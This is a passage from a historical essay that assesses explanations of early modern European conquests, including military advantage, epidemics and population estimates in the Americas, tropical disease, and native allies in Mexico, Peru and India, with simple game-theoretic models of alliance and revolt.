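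The bias also works in the other direction. Khwaja 'Abdul Karim, a mid-eighteenth-century Delhi writer whom Subrahmanyam and Parker discuss, noticed that the Marathas never dared to attack Calcutta or the French settlement of Chandernagore, although great merchants kept their goods there. He attributed this mainly to European unity. If he was right, the settlements were strong enough to deter the Marathas, who had taken Bassein, but a record of battles would not show this strength.

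Much depends on which opponents count as typical, since "Asia" included both the Mughal empire and small port sultanates. Charney (2024), in *Firearms and Maritime Gunpowder States of Asia*, finds that state institutions to support large armies with firearms did not develop, or developed much less, throughout maritime Asia. Europeans made most of their early conquests among such states. Gordon also mentions the Philippines, where Spain gained control of territory earlier and more deeply than other Europeans did elsewhere in Asia. Sharman's account works best for the great land empires, where most Asians lived.

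Sharman also extends the story to the present and argues that Europeans did not win in the end, because they lost their empires in the twentieth century. Kinkel finds this persuasive as a correction to tales of permanent Western dominance. But the argument has little bearing on the years before 1800, since the reasons Britain left India in 1947 are not evidence of whether its soldiers had an advantage at Plassey.

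### Equal quality or small numbers?

Most of the European forces in the table were small and far from home. In 1687, while the English company was fighting in Bengal, Aurangzeb had 100,000 men outside Golconda, about 167 for every soldier the company had sent. He never had to use that army against the English, but he could have. Even if one English soldier had been worth ten of Aurangzeb's, the company could not have beaten the empire on land.

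A defeat at long odds is therefore very weak evidence about the quality of the troops. It shows only that the European advantage per soldier was too small to make up for the difference in numbers, and at a hundred to one even a very large advantage could be too small. The defeat at Alcácer Quibir is much more informative because the odds were about three to one. Sebastian's men were evidently not worth three Moroccans each under the conditions in which he made them fight, although his reckless march inland makes it hard to separate the quality of his troops from his own mistakes.

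Armies that fought near home provide a better test of Sharman's claim, because distance cannot explain their defeats. In 1775 Spain landed about 20,000 men near Algiers and withdrew them within days, after heavy losses. In Black's collection, Christopher Storrs judges that Spain was still failing to deal effectively with its North African opponents well into the eighteenth century. Spain's capture of Oran in 1732 only recovered a port it had lost earlier.

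Kinkel adds that European states sent large professional armies against a non-European enemy, the Ottomans, only in North Africa and eastern Europe, and that they lost more often than they won. This is strong evidence against general European military superiority in the sixteenth century and much of the seventeenth. The evidence is weaker for the period after 1683, when the Habsburgs and their allies drove the Ottomans out of most of Hungary. Sharman attributes the later Ottoman decline to Russia and to internal troubles, such as the growing power of the Janissaries, but the Ottomans lost Hungary before Russia's main victories.

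The Ottomans are also a poor counterexample to the military revolution thesis. As Abián Cubillo says, they succeeded with professional infantry, firearms and effective sieges of bastioned forts, which are much the same methods that proponents of the thesis credit for European success. Their victories show that western Europe had no monopoly on those methods, but they don't show that the methods were useless.

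Sharman's comparison of army sizes has a similar problem. He points out that the Qing and the Mughals had more soldiers than France in the late seventeenth century, but Abián Cubillo objects that China had almost six times as many people as France. By Subrahmanyam and Parker's figures, the Qing used about 550,000 troops against the southern rebels in the 1670s. France had about 400,000 men at its wartime peak a generation later, so it raised more than four times as many soldiers relative to its population. That suggests the French state demanded more of its people, but it would not have helped a French army in China, where the total number of Chinese soldiers would have mattered.

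The most detailed test for India is de Jesus's study of sixteenth-century Portuguese land warfare. According to Odegard, de Jesus concludes that Black's account fits these wars better than Parker's. Any advantage the Portuguese had in western India did not let them take and hold large territories. They may still have had an advantage per soldier, as Albuquerque's pikemen seem to have had near Goa.

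Failure to conquer is strong evidence against general military superiority but only weak evidence against a narrower advantage in equipment or training. Sharman sometimes infers from the lack of general superiority that Europeans also lacked the narrower advantage. Hoffman makes the opposite mistake when he treats the success of small forces as a measure of their technology. Both need to know how many men, how much food and how much local help each side had before they can infer much about weapons from the result of a battle.

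Bengal is the hardest case to explain by deference. Deference explains why the English company was there in 1750, with a fortified settlement and a long list of privileges from the Mughal emperor, but not how the company became the province's ruler fifteen years later. StrategyPage criticises *Empires of the Weak* for failing to account properly for British success in India. Sharman attributes much of that success to the weakness of the Mughal empire. But that weakness gave every army in India an opportunity, including the Marathas, who had beaten the Portuguese at Bassein and were raiding Bengal in the 1740s.

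## Epidemics and ecological change

In the Americas, smallpox, measles and other new diseases killed far more people than European soldiers did. Many historians therefore treat epidemics as the main reason Europeans gained so much land there. Disease gave the East India Company no advantage in Bengal.

### Crosby's virgin-soil argument

Alfred Crosby gave the argument its best-known form in *The Columbian Exchange* (1972) and a 1976 article. He described people in a virgin-soil epidemic as "immunologically almost defenseless". Jones points out in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003) that the 1976 article put little weight on inherited weakness and also blamed hunger and the chaos of colonisation. Later writers often reduced Crosby's argument to the claim that Native Americans had "no immunity".

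People may inherit genes that make a disease less dangerous, or they may gain protection by surviving it. Smallpox and measles circulated constantly in Europe, so most adults there had survived them in childhood and could not catch them again. In Mexico in 1520, only the newcomers had this protection.

The second kind of protection makes a great difference even if genes play no part. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 40 births a year, every child catches smallpox, and 30 percent of them die. The town loses 12 children a year, or 240 in twenty years, and new births replace them. If smallpox reaches a similar town for the first time and 800 people catch it, the same death rate also kills 240 people, but in a single season, and many of them are adults whose work the town depends on.

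A similar epidemic struck Iceland, which had too few people for smallpox to circulate permanently. When the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed 36 percent of the population in a year, by Jones's figures. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) gives a lower figure of 20 to 25 percent. Icelanders were Europeans, so a genetic difference between Europeans and Native Americans cannot explain the deaths in Iceland.

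The evidence that Europeans had evolved greater resistance to these diseases than Native Americans is weak. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, which left little time for natural selection to make Europeans resistant. Doctors who vaccinated isolated peoples in the Amazon against measles found normal immune responses. The immunologist Francis Black suggested that Native Americans may instead have been vulnerable because their immune genes were unusually similar to one another. Measles adapts to the person it infects, so it may be more dangerous when the next person has a similar immune system. Jones considers this plausible but unproven.

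Ancient DNA has not settled the question. *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts* (Blevins, Ávila-Arcos and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study which concluded that the Black Death had changed Europeans' immune genes within a few generations. A 2025 reanalysis found no good evidence of this. A gene variant that makes tuberculosis more dangerous did become much rarer in Europe after the Bronze Age, so disease can change a population's genes, but in this case it took a very long time.

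### Why Eurasia had the diseases

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) tries to explain why the deadliest diseases crossed the Atlantic in only one direction. Diamond starts with geography. Eurasia is widest from east to west, so crops and livestock could spread a long way without leaving the climate that suited them. The Americas stretch from north to south, so crops that spread along them had to adapt to new climates. Eurasian farmers therefore had more kinds of crops and animals, and their food surpluses supported large, dense populations.

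The diseases arose where dense populations lived beside livestock and caught germs from the animals. A disease such as measles needs a constant supply of new victims, because each patient either dies or becomes immune within weeks. Only a connected population of several hundred thousand has enough births to keep it going. Central Mexico had enough people, but the Americas had few domestic animals from which such diseases could come.

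Later research supports part of this account. Blevins and colleagues report that researchers used a measles genome from 1914 to date the virus's origin to the Bronze Age, around the time of the first cities. But the Americas had more diseases of their own than older histories suggested. People in Peru had tuberculosis before Columbus, in a form that came from seals or sea lions. In *An ancient genome of Streptococcus pyogenes from a pre-Columbian Bolivian mummy*, Valverde, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) add a bacterium that can cause scarlet fever, a disease Jones had listed as apparently absent before 1492. Smallpox and measles still seem to have arrived with Europeans.

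Jones objects that Diamond set out to refute racial explanations of history but ends up arguing that peoples differ in their inherited immunity. This is a fair criticism of Diamond's claim that Eurasians evolved resistance. His larger argument does not need that claim, however, because childhood exposure is enough to explain why smallpox spared most Spaniards in Mexico.

### How an epidemic weakens a state

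When most of a village falls ill at once, few people are well enough to fetch water, cook or nurse the sick, and some patients die who would have lived with simple care. If the epidemic comes at planting time, the village also goes hungry the following year. Hunger weakens the body's defences, so the next disease kills a larger share. Measles makes this worse because it suppresses the immune system for a time and leaves survivors more vulnerable to tuberculosis.

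Epidemics also killed rulers. The Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac died of smallpox in 1520 after about eighty days in power. Cortés reported that allied towns had lost their lords too and asked him to approve new ones. This gave him influence over his allies that he had not won in battle.

In Peru the Inca emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, probably in an epidemic, and so did his chosen heir. The Incas had no rule that gave the throne to the eldest son, and two of Huayna Capac's other sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, fought a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived. Many historians think that smallpox had spread south from the Spanish settlements ahead of him, but the descriptions of the emperor's illness are late and inconsistent.

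A disputed succession gives invaders an opportunity but doesn't guarantee conquest. Aurangzeb and his brothers fought a war for the Mughal throne in 1658, and no European power could take advantage of it. Pizarro still had to capture Atahualpa and then find support among the losing side in the Inca war of succession.

### Three epidemics in Mexico

The worst of the epidemics came well after Cortés's victory in 1521, though accounts of the conquest often treat them all as one long disaster. The later two are called *cocoliztli*, which means "pestilence" in Nahuatl, the Aztec language.

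| Year it began | Time from the fall of Tenochtitlan | Disease | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1520 | 1 year before | Smallpox | 30–50% of the Indigenous population, but some historians think far fewer |
| 1545 | 24 years after | Cocoliztli, cause uncertain | Up to 80% |
| 1576 | 55 years after | Cocoliztli, cause uncertain | 5 to 10 million, together with 1545 |

Only the smallpox epidemic of 1520 could have helped Cortés to win, a point that also matters to the writers on AI who argue over his victory. The historian Francis Brooks compared five of the main sources and concluded that the epidemic was mild, no worse than an ordinary outbreak in Europe. He thought that Franciscan friars had created a myth of mass death. In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, McCaa (1995) defends the older view that the epidemic was severe. He points out that it is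 the best-documented virgin-soil epidemic of the period, so if it was mild, the case for catastrophe elsewhere becomes much weaker. The death of a ruler and many lesser lords within a few months also counts against Brooks, although it doesn't establish whether a tenth of the population died or half.

Geneticists investigated the unknown cause of the 1545 epidemic by studying victims buried in a cemetery at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, in southern Mexico. In *Salmonella enterica genomes recovered from victims of a major 16th century epidemic* (first released in 2017, published in full in 2018), Vågene, Campana and colleagues searched the skeletons for DNA from every bacterium and DNA virus with a known genome. The only plausible cause they found was Paratyphi C, a type of salmonella that causes a disease similar to typhoid. They eventually recovered its DNA from ten people and called it a strong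 candidate for the cause of the epidemic.

Spaniards may well have brought *Salmonella enterica* to Mexico. The same bacterium infected a woman in Norway in about 1200. In *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona (Spain)*, de-Dios, Carrión and colleagues (2021) found a close relative of the Mexican strain in a soldier of the Spanish army. They estimate that the two strains had a common ancestor around 1300, almost two centuries before Columbus sailed. This fits a European origin, although they recovered only about 30 percent of the genome of the soldier's strain, and he died a century after the Mexican epidemic.

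It is less certain that Paratyphi C caused the epidemic. Witnesses described heavy bleeding, dark urine and death within three or four days, which sounds more like a haemorrhagic virus than typhoid. Many such viruses have RNA genes, and RNA rarely survives in old bones, so the search could not have found them. Guevara Flores, Bravo-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Ancient genomic insights into Salmonella enterica Paratyphi C from Central Mexico*, have since studied more of the ancient bacteria. Blevins and colleagues note that Paratyphi C also appears in colonial graves unconnected with any epidemic, so it may have been a common infection that many victims happened to carry. They consider the cause of the epidemic still unknown.

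Historians have autopsy reports for 1576 from a hospital for Indigenous patients in Mexico City. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* (2021) notes that the cocoliztli epidemics killed Indigenous people most often, then Africans, and Europeans least. Europeans may have acquired some protection in childhood, but they also had better food and housing, and either could explain the pattern.

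### How the starting estimate determines the loss

The first full census of central Mexico dates from 1568, almost fifty years after Cortés landed, and historians have used it to estimate a population of about 2.7 million. All earlier figures are reconstructions. Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook estimated the 1519 population at 25.3 million, using records of the tribute that Aztec provinces paid. They converted the goods into a common value, divided by an assumed payment per household, multiplied by an assumed household size, and added people who paid no tribute.

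Errors in such a calculation multiply. If three of the assumptions could each be 30 percent too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to more than twice as large. R. A. Zambardino examined the uncertainties in Borah and Cook's method and got a range of 2.2 to 28 million. The bottom of that range is below the figure for 1568, which would mean the population grew during the epidemics.

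Ángel Rosenblat rejected the early tribute records, relied on later colonial counts, and estimated the population of the whole of Mexico at only about 4.5 million. Thomas Whitmore's computer model of farming, population and disease yields an estimate of about 16 million. Henry Dobyns proposed up to 52 million for central Mexico alone.

Estimates for the whole hemisphere vary just as widely. Alfred Kroeber's figure from the 1930s was 8.4 million, Dobyns's was as high as 112 million, and the geographer William Denevan settled on 54 million in 1992. Koch and colleagues collected 119 regional estimates and added them together in every possible combination. The middle result was 60.5 million, and half the results fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million.

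The table keeps the later population fixed and changes only the starting estimate:

| Region | Estimate | Before contact (millions) | Later population (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Rosenblat | 4.5 | 2.7 in 1568 | 40% |
| Mexico | Whitmore | 16 | 2.7 | 83% |
| Mexico | Borah and Cook | 25.3 | 2.7 | 89% |
| Mexico | Dobyns | 52 | 2.7 | 95% |
| Americas | Kroeber | 8.4 | 6 in 1600 | 29% |
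| Americas | Rosenblat | 13.4 | 6 | 55% |
| Americas | Denevan | 54 | 6 | 89% |
| Americas | Koch and colleagues | 60.5 | 6 | 90% |
| Americas | Dobyns | 112 | 6 | 95% |

(The figure for 1568 covers only central Mexico, so the table overstates the loss for Rosenblat and Whitmore, who estimated the whole country.)

Estimates of the number of deaths in the Americas differ more than fortyfold, from 2.4 million to 106 million. The high estimates differ much less in the percentage of people who died. Doubling the starting population from Denevan's figure to Dobyns's raises the loss only from 89 to 95 percent. The most important question for explaining the conquest is therefore whether the hemisphere had closer to 10 million people or 50 million.

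Koch and colleagues put the population loss at 87 to 92 percent, but the evidence justifies a wider range. They counted every published estimate equally, regardless of quality, so their range reflects how much scholars disagree and leaves out errors they might share. They also fixed the population in 1600 at 6 million. Published figures for the seventeenth century run from 4.5 to 14.4 million, which would put the loss between 76 and 93 percent.

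Some of the high estimates are also circular. Dobyns took the lowest population a region reached and multiplied it by an assumed ratio of decline. For Central America, he multiplied 540,000 by 20 and by 25, which gave 10.8 to 13.5 million. That total is not evidence that 95 percent of the people died, because Dobyns assumed that decline in calculating it.

The death rates in the previous table depend on the same estimates. If smallpox killed 40 percent of Borah and Cook's 25.3 million, and the epidemic of 1545 killed 80 percent of the rest, about 3 million people remained, which is close to the 1568 figure. The same death rates applied to Rosenblat's 4.5 million leave only 540,000, so his starting population implies much milder epidemics.

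Sediments provide some independent evidence of population decline. Farmers across the Americas used fire to clear land, so charcoal in lake beds should become scarcer when they die or leave. Koch and colleagues examined 24 charcoal records. They found less burning in the sixteenth century in 12 of them, and attribute six of those declines to population loss. The other 12 show no clear trend. People evidently abandoned farmland in several regions, but charcoal cannot show how many had lived there.

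### Did colonial rule make the epidemics deadlier?

Jones accepts that epidemics killed huge numbers of Native Americans but denies that such losses were inevitable. His main evidence is how much the losses varied. Estimates he takes from the geographer Linda Newson imply a decline of 98 percent on the coast of Peru and 71 percent in the highlands. Chiapas, in southern Mexico, lost 80 percent and Nicaragua 97.5 percent. The Navajo population grew steadily after Europeans arrived. Jones argues that if lack of immunity were the whole explanation, people with similar immune systems should have suffered more similar losses.

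He is probably right that social conditions explain much of this. Spaniards shipped large numbers of Nicaraguans abroad as slaves, for example, and Maya towns under close Spanish control had higher death rates than more isolated ones. But the contrast between coast and highlands is weaker evidence than he suggests. Malaria and many intestinal parasites thrive in hot lowlands, so altitude could have produced part of the difference under any government.

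Jones also shows that people with long experience of these diseases died in large numbers when living conditions were poor. Smallpox killed nearly 40 percent of the Union soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War, and measles killed 40 percent of infected soldiers during the siege of Paris in 1870–71. At Jamestown, 80 percent of the first English settlers died between 1607 and 1625, from hunger as well as disease.

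Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund developed this criticism in *Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection on North America. Its contributors argue that war, enslavement, forced removal and hunger killed people directly and also made epidemics deadlier. In the American Southeast, for example, Kelton finds no good evidence that smallpox swept through the region until 1696, although Europeans had visited since the early sixteenth century. By then English traders were buying captives from Native raiders across a wide area. The trade brought distant communities into contact, and people afraid of raids crowded into fortified towns where the disease spread easily.

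The Spanish may have contributed to the 1545 epidemic in a similar way. Popular Science's *Scientists just uncovered the cause of a massive epidemic using 500-year-old teeth* reports a suggestion that they had moved people into new settlements and changed local farming. Together with drought, these changes could have contaminated food and water, through which salmonella spreads.

Defenders of the virgin-soil argument can reply that some epidemics struck before colonists could disrupt much. When the English captain John Smith sailed along New England in 1614, he found the coast full of people. Five years later, before the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth, another captain found villages empty. Jones himself grants that disease sometimes devastated communities that seemed otherwise intact.

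Koch and colleagues add that the Americas suffered many new diseases, one after another. If eight epidemics each kill 30 percent of the people then alive, only about 6 percent of the original population remains. But this assumes that nobody has more children than are needed to replace ordinary deaths. The next table spreads the eight epidemics over a century and lets the population grow between them:

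| Growth per year between epidemics | Share of original population left after a century | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 94% |
| 1% | 16% | 84% |
| 2% | 42% | 58% |

Both sides can therefore be largely right. New diseases could cause a terrible decline even under a mild government, while forced labour, hunger and lost land could turn a 60 percent loss into a 90 percent loss by preventing recovery. Jones calculates that a 90 percent fall over a century requires an average decline of only 2.3 percent a year, which a modest excess of deaths over births could produce.

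Disease helped Spain most by keeping the Indigenous population from recovering. Conquered peoples often rebelled successfully once a new generation had grown up. The Vietnamese, for example, drove out the Ming twenty years after being conquered. In Mexico, each Indigenous generation was smaller than the last for more than a century, while more Spaniards kept arriving.

### Animals, crops and weeds

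In *Ecological Imperialism* (1986), Crosby extended his argument from germs to the other living things Europeans brought with them. He asked why people of European descent became the majority in temperate countries as far apart as Canada, Argentina and New Zealand. He called these places "Neo-Europes" and argued that settlers did best where their animals and plants also flourished.

Cattle and horses that escaped onto the grasslands of Argentina could multiply without much human help because they had plenty to eat and few predators. If a herd doubles every four years, 100 cattle become more than 100,000 in forty years. The animals trampled and ate native grasses, many of which could not survive heavy grazing. Eurasian plants such as clover had long grown alongside livestock, so they spread over the damaged ground and fed more animals. Later settlers found land that already suited the farming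 they knew.

European livestock harmed Native farmers. In New England, settlers' pigs and cattle ate their crops, and settlers then fenced or seized the land. In Mexico, huge flocks of sheep ruined fields and left people short of food, which made them more vulnerable to the next epidemic. But horses also strengthened Native resistance, helping the Comanches and the Mapuche keep the Spaniards out for generations.

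Crosby's argument explains settlement in temperate lands better than it explains conquest before 1800. Settlers occupied much of Argentina, Australia and the North American interior only in the nineteenth century. In Mexico and Peru, Spain's richest possessions, people of Native descent still far outnumbered Europeans in 1800.

### Where disease worked against Europeans

In tropical Africa the newcomers were the ones without protection. The historian Philip Curtin used British army medical records to compare death rates among soldiers at different stations. The figures date from about 1817 to 1838, before the regular use of quinine:

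| Station | Deaths per 1,000 British soldiers per year |
|---|---|
| Britain | 15 |
| Cape Colony, South Africa | 16 |
| Madras, India | 52 |
| Bengal, India | 71 |
| Jamaica | 130 |
| Sierra Leone, West Africa | 483 |

The British army would have had to send 4,830 replacements to keep 1,000 men in Sierra Leone for ten years, compared with about 150 for a garrison at home. Some of the men had been sent there as punishment and may already have been in poor health, but black soldiers in British service at the same station died at a rate of only about 30 per 1,000. Most of these soldiers had probably survived yellow fever or malaria in childhood. Some also carried the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria and is a much clearer case of inherited resistance than anything known for smallpox.

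These death rates help explain why Europeans in West Africa mostly stayed in coastal forts and bought slaves from African rulers and merchants. In Angola, armies that the Portuguese could not beat also held them back. South Africa's mild climate was much healthier for Europeans, and the Dutch colony at the Cape grew into a large settler society.

Disease could also protect a European colony. Yellow fever reached the Caribbean from Africa in the seventeenth century, and people who grew up there often became immune. When Britain attacked the Spanish port of Cartagena in 1741, the disease killed thousands of newly arrived British troops, and the attack failed.

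Curtin's figures suggest that disease in Asia hurt Europeans more than it hurt local people. British soldiers in Bengal died at almost five times the rate of soldiers in Britain. The East India Company had a strong reason to recruit Indians, who cost less and were much more likely to survive the climate.

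## Local allies and soldiers

By the early nineteenth century, about six in seven soldiers in the East India Company's army were Indian. Europeans were an even smaller minority in the force that took Tenochtitlan in 1521. Local people did most of the fighting in many conquests in between, so it matters why they joined and why they seldom drove the Europeans out afterwards.

*Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk 2007) collects studies of the native armies that fought beside the Spaniards in Mexico and Central America. The lower of the table's two counts for Tenochtitlan comes from the opening chapter, by Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall. The figures for Angola, Java and India are rough modern estimates.

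| Campaign or army | Europeans | Local soldiers on their side | European share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | about 500 | at least 24,000 | 2% or less | Oudijk and Restall |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 904 | 75,000 | 1.2% | Hoffman |
| Guatemala, 1523–24 | 250 | 5,000–7,000 | 3–5% | Oudijk and Restall |
| Peru, capture of Atahualpa, 1532 | 167 | none | 100% | Hoffman |
| Peru, siege of Cuzco, 1536–37 | 190 | no reliable count | unknown | Hoffman |
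| Angola, battle of Mbwila, 1665 | about 450 musketeers, not all European | perhaps 7,000–15,000 | 6% at most | rough estimate |
| Java, march on Kediri, 1678 | part of a Dutch company force of under 2,000 | the rest of that force and several thousand Javanese | a small minority | rough estimate |
| East India Company, about 1805 | about 25,000 | about 155,000 | 14% | rough estimate |

Counts of native soldiers in Mexico are uncertain partly because Spaniards often listed the captains instead. Each captain led a squadron of either 200 or 400 men. Cempoala, a city near the Gulf coast, gave Cortés forty captains, who could have led 8,000 or 16,000 men in total.

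Spanish leaders also had reasons to leave their allies out of their accounts. Pedro de Alvarado, who led the invasion of Guatemala, did not mention any in his first letter to Cortés, and in his second he mentioned five or six thousand of them in parentheses. Native towns that petitioned the Spanish king for rewards had reason to emphasize their contributions. Xochimilco, just south of Tenochtitlan, claimed to have sent 12,000 men to the siege.

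Restall's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) later put the Spanish share of the attackers at Tenochtitlan below 1 percent. He says the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, roughly a tenth of the company, in one battle in late June. That implies a company of about 700 and, if Restall's percentage is right, more than 70,000 attackers, which is close to Hoffman's figure.

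### Mexico and Peru as coalition wars

Cortés and his first important ally, the ruler of Cempoala, used each other. The ruler complained of Aztec tribute and proposed an alliance with Tlaxcala, an independent state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. He also told Cortés that Aztec warriors in the nearby town of Tizapancingo were destroying his fields. Cortés marched there with 2,000 of Cempoala's soldiers and discovered that the ruler was settling an old quarrel with a neighbour.

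Cempoala's lords then chose Cortés's route to Tenochtitlan. Another local ruler advised him to go through Cholula, which was subject to the Aztecs, but the men from Cempoala led him through Tlaxcala instead. According to Oudijk and Restall, Cortés became involved in regional politics there, often without knowing it.

Many of the besiegers in 1521 were subjects of the Aztec empire. Some came from Tetzcoco, one of the three cities that had ruled it. These allies came and went as they judged best. After the defeat in June, tens of thousands went home to their families and fields, and returned in July when the defenders were losing. Cortés was leading a coalition more than an army, since the Spaniards could not have stopped their allies from leaving.

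Some allies made conquests of their own. In 1584 a nobleman from Tepexi, in what is now the Mexican state of Puebla, asked for exemption from tribute because of his grandfather Matzatzin's deeds. He said that Matzatzin had sworn loyalty to the king of Spain in 1520, received a lance, a sword and the title of captain, and conquered as many as twenty towns to the south before Tenochtitlan fell. About thirty witnesses supported him, and he got the exemption.

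Oudijk and Restall think the story of this campaign is probably true, although no Spanish chronicler mentions it and the grandson stood to gain from telling it. They point out that the towns lay along two main trade routes from central Mexico to the south, which suggests a deliberate plan. Most of the towns already owed Matzatzin some tribute. By conquering them again in the name of a distant king, he could keep the share that had gone to the Aztecs.

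The coalition continued to expand after 1521. Native soldiers from central Mexico fought in Guatemala, Honduras and Yucatan, usually under their own captains and banners, and some settled there. They suffered heavy losses. Of 300 who left on a campaign of about 100 days in El Salvador, 140 came back.

Other native people kept the expeditions moving. Before Cempoala lent Cortés 400 porters, the Spaniards had carried their own bags. Later even a low-ranking conquistador who couldn't afford a horse had two porters. Local rulers supplied food, and guides warned of ambushes and cleared the roads. As long as the Spaniards had allies along the way, this help solved the problem that had kept the Portuguese in India close to their boats.

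In Peru, Pizarro gained native allies soon after he captured Atahualpa. Huascar's supporters, who had just lost the civil war, welcomed the men who had killed his rival Atahualpa. The Incas had conquered the Huanca of the central highlands and the Cañari of what is now Ecuador during the previous century, and both peoples also joined the Spaniards. Huanca lords later gave a Spanish court detailed accounts, kept on knotted cords, of the men and food they had supplied. According to Wikipedia's *Indian auxiliaries*, native people who helped the Spaniards in Peru were known by the local word *yanakuna*.

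### Why people joined

Hatred of the Aztecs explains why Tlaxcala sided with the Spanish in 1519 better than it explains why Tlaxcalans were still fighting in Guatemala years after Tenochtitlan had fallen. Oudijk and Restall suggest that the Tlaxcalans expected the usual rewards of conquest. In central Mexico, a victorious lord divided the land among the captains who had fought for him and gave them people to work it. In 1571, families in Guatemala whose ancestors had come from Mexico claimed land and tribute from the Spanish crown on this basis.

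The Tlaxcalans said that Cortés had promised them land as well. The evidence is thin, and the petitioners wrote decades later, when they had learned what a Spanish court would reward. No native source from the 1520s records what the allies expected.

Some native soldiers had no choice about serving. After 1521 the Spanish crown gave many conquistadors an *encomienda*, the right to the tribute and labour of a native community. Many of the soldiers whom Alvarado and his brother took to Guatemala came from communities the brothers held in *encomienda*. In the same collection, John Chuchiak shows that Spaniards forced large numbers of people from as far away as Honduras to serve in the conquest of Yucatan.

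In northern India, by contrast, Europeans could hire soldiers in a market older than the Mughal empire. The historian Dirk Kolff describes it in *Peasants Fighting for a Living in Early Modern North India* (2013). The monsoon often failed, so peasant families spread their risks by sending young men to fight for pay. He estimates that at least a tenth of adult men in the early seventeenth century were available for hire as foot soldiers. A Mughal census in the 1590s counted four million armed men on foot under local landholders, far more than any emperor could employ or disarm.

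Most of these men needed a broker to join an emperor's army. Brokers were at first the heads of local clans and later independent recruiters called *jamadars*. They negotiated with a ruler, brought him a whole unit and commanded it in the field. The soldiers were loyal to their broker, who avoided committing himself to one ruler and might have friends on both sides of a war.

The East India Company recruited from an existing market for soldiers. Eastern Uttar Pradesh and western Bihar had supplied infantry to the Afghan ruler Sher Shah in the 1530s and later to the Mughals. By the 1710s the Company employed some men from these areas. In 1773 young villagers came to its parade grounds every day to ask for work.

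Few of the Indians who conquered India for a foreign company would have seen a soldier from another part of India as a countryman whom they ought not to fight. Cambridge University Press, introducing a South Indian soldier named Madar Khan, calls it anachronistic to apply today's ideas of national or racial identity to such men.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

Ronald Robinson, a historian of the British Empire, built a general theory around arrangements like these in his 1972 essay "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism". He objected that earlier theories looked for the causes of empire almost entirely in Europe. According to Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues in *Cooperation and Empire*, Robinson thought local collaboration helped to create, preserve and eventually end empires. Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, adds that in Robinson's view collaboration also made British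 influence work in places that Britain never formally ruled.

European governments wanted to spend little on empire and sent few people to run it, so they needed local rulers, landlords or merchants who could collect taxes, keep order and supply soldiers. These partners cooperated because they gained wealth or protection, but they were useful only while their own people obeyed them. If the Europeans demanded too much, their partners either lost their followers or changed sides. Cooperation made empire possible, but the need to maintain it limited what the Europeans could take. When they ran out of partners, they had to pay for rule by force or leave.

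Tlaxcala is an early example of the limits on what the Spanish could demand of local allies. In 1560 the viceroy, the king's governor in Mexico, asked its council for settlers to colonise the northern frontier. The council first agreed and then refused. When a later viceroy asked again in 1590, the council sent about 1,500 men, women and children, but only in return for noble status, freedom from tribute and the right to ride horses and carry weapons.

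Bührer and colleagues concede that Robinson's thesis may have been something of a truism, since any government needs help from some of the people it rules. They also criticise him for concentrating on elites and dividing people too neatly into colonisers and colonised. Many people had no part in the bargain. A porter whose lord sent him to carry a Spaniard's bags got little in return, and a slave got nothing. The theory is most useful when it leads historians to ask what a particular ally received and what else he could have done.

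### Why the allies did not turn on the Europeans

When Tenochtitlan surrendered, about 1,000 Spaniards were among tens of thousands of armed allies. Those allies could almost certainly have killed all the Spaniards if they had acted together.

A simple game shows why local powers might have let the Spaniards in. Suppose two local powers, A and B, are enemies, and an outsider offers to help either one. If both refuse, the outsider leaves and each keeps its independence, worth 5. If only one accepts, it defeats the other and gets 7, while the loser gets 1. If both accept, the outsider plays them off against each other and dominates both, and each gets 3. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first.

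| | B refuses | B allies |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| A allies | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by allying, and the same is true for B. Both therefore ally and get 3, although they could have had 5, and neither has to be foolish or deceived for this to happen. Ghulam Husain Khan, an official from a family that had long served the rulers of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s, even though he described how the Company's misrule was draining the province's wealth. Refusing would not have stopped the Company, and it would have left him without a position.

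The game may make Tlaxcala's decision look worse than it was. Aztec territory surrounded Tlaxcala and cut it off from much of its trade. If independence under those conditions was worth only 2, even a result of 3 under Spanish rule was an improvement.

The choice changes once the main enemy has fallen. Suppose that each ally now gets 3 if it stays loyal. If both revolt and win, each gets 6, because the old enemy is gone as well. A revolt that fails brings 0, and an ally that revolts alone always fails. Each ally must then decide how likely the other is to join. The outsider can discourage a revolt by bringing in reinforcements, which lower the chance of success, or by granting privileges, which make loyalty more attractive:

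| What the outsider does | Value of loyalty | Chance that a joint revolt wins | How sure each ally must be that the other will join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 100% | more than 50% |
| Grants privileges | 4 | 100% | more than 67% |
| Brings reinforcements | 3 | 60% | more than 83% |
| Both | 4 | 60% | revolt never pays |

In the last row, even a joint revolt is worth 3.6 on average, less than the 4 from staying loyal. The outsider doesn't have to give privileges to both allies, because if one of them will never revolt, the other would have to fight alone.

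Pizarro recognised Manco as Inca emperor in 1533, but in 1536 Manco rebelled and besieged Cuzco. Cañari soldiers and some of Manco's own relatives helped the Spaniards hold the city. Ships brought reinforcements to the coast from Panama, Mexico and the Caribbean. In 1537 another Spanish force returned from Chile with Manco's half-brother Paullu, whom the Spaniards then recognised as emperor in Manco's place. Paullu had more to gain from loyalty than from joining the revolt. Manco retreated to the mountains, where his successors held out until 1572.

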